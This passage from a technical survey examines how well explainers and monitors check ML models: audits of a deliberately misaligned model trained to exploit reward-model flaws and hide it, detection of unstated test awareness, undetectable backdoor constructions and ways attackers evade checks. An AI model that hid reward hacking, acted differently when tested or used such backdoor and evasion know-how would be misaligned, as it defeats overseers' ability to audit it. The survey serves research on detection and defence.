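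A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers in place of human raters during ordinary training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Another language model acted as auditor, and it succeeded if it discovered that the misaligned model's odd habits came from what that model had learned about reward models.

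Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new method and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other tools for examining activations. This is an improvement, though auditors using the method still usually failed. The descriptions mainly helped them connect a habit with its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

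Li and colleagues' objection also applies here. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained what the invented documents had taught that model. When it described chocolate in a recipe as a known flaw of reward models, it may have drawn this from the activation or from its own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter if the description is meant to explain why the model added chocolate on that occasion.

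### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Safety tests are only informative if a model behaves as it would in real use, and recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects this without writing it. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activations there. A separate language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

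By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 16 percent of the tests for destructive actions while programming, though this never appeared in its output. The rate was 26 percent on a widely used set of programming problems and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. These rates are easy to misread because one mention of a test among 50 descriptions is enough to count as awareness. If mentions were independent of one another, a rate of 26 percent would mean that only about 0.6 percent of the descriptions contained one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

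The evidence for using the measure in such comparisons is fairly good. Steering the model's activations towards or away from a state associated with testing raised or lowered the measure as expected. Rewriting prompts from eleven tests to sound more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged in every case. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the relevant passage. Describing every token would avoid this, but is impractical for long responses because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

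Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. They point out that it could be a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format, and that the comparisons would all give the same results in either case. Some descriptions of the activations on programming problems name the benchmark, but this may mean only that the model recognised a familiar format.

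### False claims and a weak check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stays roughly flat throughout training. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description falsely stated that a text on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

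The reconstructor could, in principle, help separate true claims from false ones. If the activation contains nothing about a white jacket, deleting the jacket from the description should increase the reconstruction error very little. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. Deleting a false claim that was close to the subject also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, so the reconstructor seems to use claims that are nearly right.

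All of this concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody has a similar record for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the ones an auditor most wants to verify. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works for cases like the Russian answers, where researchers could search the training data, but fails for hidden intentions, where there may be no other method.

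### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Their main argument is that a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a two-part description. The first part says that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, the score doesn't depend much on whether the second is true, false or missing. The second part may shift the reconstruction a little, but then the loss rewards it for the shift and not for being true.

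Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns a related point into a proof. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. Suppose the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

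so every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, while a person who reads the description learns that the model is planning to write about a mouse. It follows that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will learn the truth from the text. This is the same weakness as the comma-and-period code of the word selectors, since here too both networks can profit from a convention that people don't share. The proof doesn't show that trained pairs behave this way, or that better reconstruction never goes with better descriptions in practice.

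Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French, all of which preserved the meaning. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training, so the pair apparently relied on little beyond the ordinary meaning. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences hurt reconstruction more, but that also removes information. Denamganaï tested two open pairs by giving one pair's descriptions to the other pair's reconstructor. For a pair built on Qwen, the outside reconstructor did as well as the pair's own. For a pair built on Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that a few private conventions had developed in that pair.

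A pair's initial training also affects how far its descriptions can be trusted. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers first trained the verbalizer to write implausible descriptions. After joint training, this pair explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal pair, but a judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal pair. Learning to reconstruct activations had hardly corrected the false descriptions. The normal pair's low figure also shows that a pair can reconstruct activations well even when most of its statements are false.

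Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 90 conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. Another language model, the judge, had to pick out the true account. If $A$ is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, and $A_0$ is the same share when the judge gets evidence from the wrong conversation, the gain is

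$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

With the full conversation as evidence, the judge's gain was between 92 and 100 percent. With the verbalizer's descriptions, it was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. With $A_0$ at 0.60, a gain of 12 percent means that the true account ranks above about 65 percent of the false ones. The descriptions were much better evidence of which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen, but they were usually not enough to determine which details were true, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would suggest. An activation oracle asked one general question gave a gain of 19 percent, little better than the 12 percent from the Qwen descriptions.

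These details were all in the conversation, so an auditor wouldn't need a verbalizer to check them. Denamganaï's last test was about whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation doesn't reveal. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its effect.

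### Improved autoencoders

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make the descriptions more complete and more accurate. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of activations from earlier tokens, whereas the original receives a single layer's activation. In a short final phase of training, a language model also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

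One of their tests bears directly on privileged information. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language from an English essay, the period of a passage from an old book, and the age of a blogger. Unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, the verbalizer's descriptions had an advantage over the text alone: for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The result is less clear than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than either using only the text, which therefore contained the information. The verbalizer's initial training also used summaries by another strong model, and it may have learned from them to comment on such details.

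All the test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a passage was written and how the model had solved mathematical problems, even though the reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information useful to an auditor when other details improve the reconstruction more.

Neither longer training nor the new design improved the detection of misleading hints. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a 2026 study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. However, Denamganaï's classifier detected the influence of a hint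 in the activations, which suggests that the verbalizers are at least partly the cause of the failure. The two studies used different models and hints, so both explanations may be right.

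## What the pairs check, and why an unforeseen attack escapes the check

The eight pairs differ in what the explainer receives, whether its training included an opponent, and which claim its rationale can support (correctness, reason or integrity). The last column lists the main attacks and tests researchers have tried.

| Pair | Explainer receives | Training | Claim it can support | Attacks and tests tried |
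|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word selector | Whole text | Cooperates with the predictor | Reason, for the predictor alone | Misleading selections from the same text |
| Word selector as a filter | Whole text, including additions | Cooperates; some selectors also learn to drop attacks | Integrity | Added sentences and words |
| Sentence writer | Input, sometimes with the predicted class | Cooperates | Correctness, weakly | Replaced words; searches for contradictions |
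| Altered face recogniser | Photograph | None of its own | Integrity | Seven fixed attacks; repeated attempts |
| Heat-map explainer | Photograph and class | Learns from the finished classifier | Reason, in part | Joint attacks on both networks |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Whole input, sometimes with the class | One selector cooperates, another competes | Correctness | Misleading selections from genuine inputs |
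| Solution writer | Problem, sometimes with a solver's working | Plays both a helpful and a sneaky role | Correctness | Convincing wrong solutions |
| Verbalizer | Predictor's activations | Cooperates with a reconstructor, or learns from questions | Reason, in part | Models trained to hide a word or a habit |

No pair supports all three claims, and none fully supports the claim about reasons. A selector's mask doesn't show why the selector chose those words, and nobody has the correct answers needed to check a verbalizer's account of what a model was planning.

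Training against an opponent helps only against the moves that opponent can make. Neither Morgana nor the sneaky prover can alter the input, so neither game trains against doctored inputs. Of these checks, only the short program that checks greatest common divisors has a proof that covers every possible prover, and it can't detect doctored inputs either. If someone changes 168 to 186 before the model receives the question, the program will accept a valid proof that the answer is 6.

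### What a clean test record supports

A pair that has caught every published attack has a good record against those attacks. Security requires a broader statement. Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that an attacker is allowed to make from a genuine input $x$, and let $y$ be the right answer. The attacker wins if $S(x)$ contains any $x'$ for which

$$f(x') \ne y \quad \text{and the check accepts } x'$$

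where $f$ is the predictor. A guarantee has to exclude this for every member of $S(x)$. Even a narrow threat model makes that set enormous. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each may move by up to two steps in either direction, the number of possible images has more than 105,000 digits.

With an explainer in place, an attacker must fool the check as well as the predictor. This can rule out many attacks, depending on how much the inputs that fool the predictor differ from those that fool the check. But the explainer is usually a trained network too, and an attacker who has its weights can search for an input that fools both, as the joint attack on heat maps did for all 1,000 test photographs.

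The attacker also has the advantage of studying the finished system before choosing a method. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, compare the usual result to a game of whack-a-mole, since blocking one attack leaves others open. One of their examples is a classifier that reports only its top class, without probabilities. This prevents the attacker from measuring which small change brings an image closer to another class, but the classifier still misclassifies the same images. The attacker can find many of them by training a substitute model, attacking it, and submitting the resulting images to the original.

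A worked example shows how much a test can establish. Suppose a team makes 300 attack images, each independently and by the same random procedure, and the check catches all of them. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

With 95 percent confidence, the check misses less than about 1 percent of the images this procedure makes. With 3,000 images and no misses, the limit would be about 0.1 percent.

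An attacker who uses a different procedure has a different miss rate. If the new procedure makes no image more than $r$ times as often as the old one did, its miss rate is at most $rp$. This limit is a useful 10 percent when $r$ is 10, but it exceeds 100 percent, and so rules nothing out, when $r$ is above about 100. If the new procedure makes an image that the old one could never have made, no finite $r$ exists, and the 300 successes are not evidence about that image.

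Even with the old procedure, if the check misses 1 percent of attacks, an attacker who can retry in private, as Carlini did against AmI, has a 50 percent chance of succeeding within about 70 attempts.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

This would matter less if protection against known attacks carried over well to new ones. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far it does in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They call an attack *unforeseen* if the defence's designer does not know of it and it leaves the image's true class unchanged. They give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones.

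They trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack, using 100 classes from ImageNet. Designers commonly train against two of these, which limit how much any single pixel or the image as a whole may change. For a classifier trained only on those two, the other six count as unforeseen. Four of the six were new attacks, which added optimised fog, snow or striped noise, or changed the compressed form of the image. One of the other two warped the image, and the other limited the sum of all pixel changes. To compare results across attacks of different strength, they scored a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained for the attack.

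| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score, per-pixel attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel attack, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel attack, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Attack with limited total change, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some protection carried over, since every attack-trained model in the table beat the ordinary one. But a designer who looked only at the per-pixel score would have chosen size 16 over size 4, gaining 17 points on the known attack and losing about 5 on the others. Past a certain point, the models were specialising in the attack used to train them.

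In the same study, random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers, but optimised versions caused confident errors. Light snowfall placed by an optimiser did more damage than heavy random snowfall. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their six attacks are exhaustive. A model that scored 100 on all six would have passed a wider test, but a seventh attack could still defeat it.

### Detecting an attack is about as hard as classifying through it

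Many of the pairs assume that noticing a doctored input is easier than classifying it correctly. In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* found that many detectors failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them. Tramèr (2021) gave another reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which proves the claim in its title for detectors of any design.

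In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. A pair that raises an alarm when its two networks disagree is therefore a detector. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr shows that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of images.

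The classifier works as follows. Given a possibly doctored image $\hat x$, it runs the detector. If the detector returns a class, the classifier returns the same class. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image, $x'$. To see why the answer is right, suppose the attacker moved the original by at most $\epsilon/2$. Then

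$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ lies within the range where the detector makes no wrong classifications. The search cannot come up empty either, because the original image is itself within reach and the detector accepts it. The converse also holds: a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$, which rejects any image that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$.

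For a neural network, searching every image within $\epsilon/2$ is too slow to build a practical classifier this way. The theorem therefore does not exclude an efficient detector for a task where no efficient classifier exists. Tramèr argues that this possibility is unlikely to help much at present, because the best robust classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, is not one, so the theorem does not cover attacks with stickers and patterned patches.

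The theorem is mainly useful for testing whether a detector's results are plausible. The results for one published CIFAR-10 detector implied 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. If so, by the theorem, there is also a slow classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a breakthrough of this kind, though none of the designers had claimed one. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Results for methods with proofs fit the theorem much better. For example, certified accuracy was 39 percent for a classifier at one distance and 37 percent for a detector at twice that distance.

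An explainer therefore doesn't obviously make robustness easier to achieve. If a classifier with an explainer appears to withstand far larger attacks than the best robust classifiers, the test was probably inadequate. This comparison is less informative when a person makes the final judgement, because most small changes to a photograph don't fool people.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

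An attacker who trains the predictor can do even better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn which few digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds nothing wrong.

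The simplest construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which can only check signatures. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of every application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Real applications almost never contain a valid signature by accident, and nobody without the secret key can make one.

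The resulting theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient test can tell the two apart by submitting inputs and observing outputs. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature checker, but still could not find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing earlier customers' altered applications would not help anyone forge a new one.

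A second theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method in which a network has one hidden layer of random weights and learns only the layer after it. The attacker follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Yet anyone with the key can flip the class of any input by changing a small fraction of the input's values.

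This limits what an explainer can contribute to an audit. If its rationales on ordinary inputs looked different for honest and backdoored networks, running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. This holds whether the explainer reads outputs, weights or activations. The theorem does not cover inputs that contain the trigger, and the rationales for those might look odd. In the network with random features, seeing a single input before and after the change is enough to recover the key.

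Goldwasser and colleagues prove the full-access result only for networks with one hidden layer, covering two types under different hardness assumptions. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature backdoor can survive it, because they show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training steps leave its weights unchanged.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a more common kind of attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels of some training examples, is weaker. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn during training which inputs count as triggers from those labels. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7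 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the proof assumes the defender has the labelled examples, which may be hard to get because they must include real triggers.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for tasks whose true answers have suitable structure. Suppose, for example, that the right answer is known to be a linear function of the input. The user can then pick a random $r$, query the model at $x + r$ and at $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query looks random, so a trigger hidden in $x$ reaches the model only in scrambled form. The user doesn't need access to the model's weights. But the method relies on a known rule that the right answers follow, and it is hard to see what that rule would be for beer reviews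 or photographs of birds.

### Proofs for every change within a limit

Unlike testing, certified defences prove that a prediction stays the same for every change in a stated set, whether or not anyone has thought of the attack. Goodfellow and Papernot had pointed to differential privacy as a model for such a defence. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what a program's output can reveal about any one person, and it does not depend on assumptions about what future attackers will know or do.

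The best-known method for images is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact limit. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common class. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change whose total size is below

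$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{z(p_A) - z(p_B)}{2}$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies as "dog" and 10 percent as "cat". Then $R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. The proof works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Even if the network's errors lie in the worst possible place, "dog" keeps its majority until the shift reaches $R$. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works. It also doesn't require the original photograph. If an attacker has moved a photograph by less than the radius certified for the doctored version, the original would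 have got the same class, because distance is the same in both directions.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change larger than $R$, some network fits the same probabilities but gives a different answer after the change, so those probabilities alone cannot certify a radius larger than $R$. On ImageNet, their classifiers were correct and certified for 49 percent of photographs at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1 and 12 percent at radius 3.

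A radius of 1 is small. It permits a change of 8 steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Darkening every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image by about 1.5 and so outside the radius. Fog, a rotated camera or a sticker will usually move it much further. The certificate also shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a dog that the smoothed classifier calls a cat can have a valid certificate for "cat".

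Smoothing still loses much accuracy on unattacked images. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, used an image generator to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. Their classifier is 88.6 percent accurate on normal photographs. The best version they tested classified 70 percent of unattacked images correctly with noise of strength 1, and 48 percent with strength 2.

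Certification is also slow. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a tight certificate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. They replace most of those runs with a calculation of how noise spreads through the network, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The calculation treats the network as roughly linear around each image. They argue that the guarantee still holds, but it then depends on an approximation that the original theorem did not need.

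Smoothing estimates its probabilities from samples, so its certificates hold only with high probability. A second family of methods avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the output score never changes by more than the input does. If the score is 0.8 away from the point where the class switches, no input change smaller than 0.8 can switch the class. Designers have to build the whole network around this property, which long kept such networks small.

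Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, their largest network certified 22.4 percent of photographs at radius 1, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier network of this family, and 41.2 percent at radius 0.14. Its accuracy without any attack was 41 percent in the first setting and 57 percent in the second. This is real progress, and the networks are far larger than any in the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe. They could grow so large because their design makes the proof easy, whereas general verification tools have to handle networks designed for other purposes. Still, the deterministic guarantee at radius 1 covers fewer photographs than smoothing did in 2019.

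For text, the natural limit is the number of words or tokens that the attacker may change. A defender can delete most of the tokens at random, run the model on what remains, and take a majority vote over many samples. Suppose a request has 200 tokens, each sample keeps 20, and an attacker has changed 3. About 73 percent of the samples then contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker cannot overturn a large enough majority, whatever the new tokens are. If the attacker changes 10, about two thirds of the samples contain at least one changed token, and the vote no longer guarantees the result.

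Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. They train the model to handle text with gaps, then delete parts of the user's text while leaving the fixed instructions intact. In tests on Llama 3, the success rate of one type of optimised attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The certificate doesn't guarantee that result. It covers only prompts that differ from a given one in a limited number of places, and someone who rewrites a harmful request from scratch need not stay within that limit.

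None of these certificates covers a rationale. They apply to the integrity claim, and to correctness only if the original prediction was right. Attaching a trained explainer to a certified classifier would not certify the explainer, so an attacker could still try to produce a misleading rationale without changing the prediction.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A few researchers have applied proof tools to the explanation itself. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, present a system, VeriX, that divides the pixels of an image $x$ into an explanation $A$ and a remainder $B$, and guarantees that

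$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ \|x'_B - x_B\| \le \epsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

If the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in the others can alter the prediction. VeriX finds these pixels with a verification tool, not a second neural network that someone could deceive. It goes through the pixels one at a time and uses the tool to check whether the prediction could change if this pixel were free to vary along with all those already released. If the tool proves that it could not, VeriX releases the pixel too. Otherwise, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, together with an example of a changed image that gets a different prediction.

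For a handwritten 2, the explanation included part of the digit and also black background pixels, because the network would have classified the image as a 0 or a 3 if those pixels had been white. A person marking the important region would probably have left the background pixels out.

If an attacker alters a prediction by changing some pixels by amounts within $\epsilon$, the guarantee means that the explanation for the doctored image must contain at least one of the changed pixels. Otherwise, they would all lie outside the explanation, where changes within $\epsilon$ cannot alter the prediction, yet restoring their original values does alter it. This holds for every attack of that size, foreseen or not. However, the explanation doesn't show which of its pixels were changed, and VeriX explains wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

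Proofs at this level of detail are slow. On small networks, VeriX needed about three minutes for each handwritten digit and 14 minutes for each traffic sign. Its explanations averaged 181 of the digit's 784 pixels for changes of up to 5 percent, and 357 pixels of the traffic sign for changes of up to 0.5 percent. Anchors, an older method without proofs, took less than half a minute. But when Wu and colleagues laid each Anchors explanation over 1,000 other images, the prediction stayed the same on all of them for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because swapping the background is a much larger change than those VeriX's proofs cover.

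The explanation also depends on the user's choice of $\epsilon$. When changes were limited to 1 percent, one of the digits had no explanation, because no permitted change could alter the prediction and VeriX released every pixel. The order in which VeriX visits the pixels affects the explanation's size, and random orders gave digit explanations averaging 294 pixels instead of 181. VeriX finds one set of pixels that suffices for the prediction, but other sets may also suffice. This is a proved version of the sufficiency test for marked words, restricted to small changes, and it does not show how the network reached its answer.

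Explanations and attacks determine each other if the guarantee covers every possible input, not only small changes. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva define an explanation as a smallest set of facts that forces the prediction, whatever the other facts are, and a counterexample as a smallest set that forces a different one. They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample in at least one fact. Otherwise, some input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

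Their example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table in a restaurant. The prediction "yes" has two explanations and three counterexamples:

| Forces "yes" | Forces "no" |
|---|---|
| Some customers inside, and a wait of at most 60 minutes | A wait of over 60 minutes |
| Weekend, not expensive, and a wait of at most 60 minutes | Not a weekend, and the restaurant is empty or full |
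| | Expensive, and the restaurant is empty or full |

To turn "yes" into "no", an attacker has to break every explanation that applies. Raising the wait above 60 minutes breaks both. Without changing the wait, the attacker must change how full the restaurant is and also make sure that the restaurant is expensive or the day is not a weekend. With the complete list of explanations, a defender can work out every possible attack, including the one that needs the smallest change. A defender can't do this with heat maps or written rationales, because they do not state conditions that guarantee the prediction.

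The theorem holds for any model that gives one answer per input. Using it requires a logical description of the model and a tool that can decide what follows from that description. A person can do this by hand for five rules, but for a large neural network the complete list could be extremely long, and a single entry might include most of the pixels. The proof also doesn't show that the model's rules are right, since a customer may well leave a half-full restaurant when the rules predict that they will wait.

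### When an imperfect check is still worth having

A check without a guarantee can still make attacks harder. How much it helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a check misses 1 percent of attacks and the operator blocks an account after five rejected inputs. An attacker who cannot practise elsewhere then has about a 5 percent chance of success per account, and each failure leaves evidence.

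The protection weakens as attempts become easier to make. Twenty accounts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 63 percent, if the attempts were independent. An attacker might also avoid most of the rejections by practising on a substitute model, as Goodfellow and Papernot describe. Keeping the explainer secret therefore delays attackers, but operators still have to plan for its discovery.

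Every false alarm takes up the defender's time, and a rationale that people must read takes time even when nothing is wrong. A spam filter can tolerate some missed attacks, because each one does little harm and the operator can update the filter the next day. With a medical diagnosis or an irreversible payment, a single missed attack may do harm that no update can undo, so a low miss rate on last year's attacks is a weak reason to trust the check.
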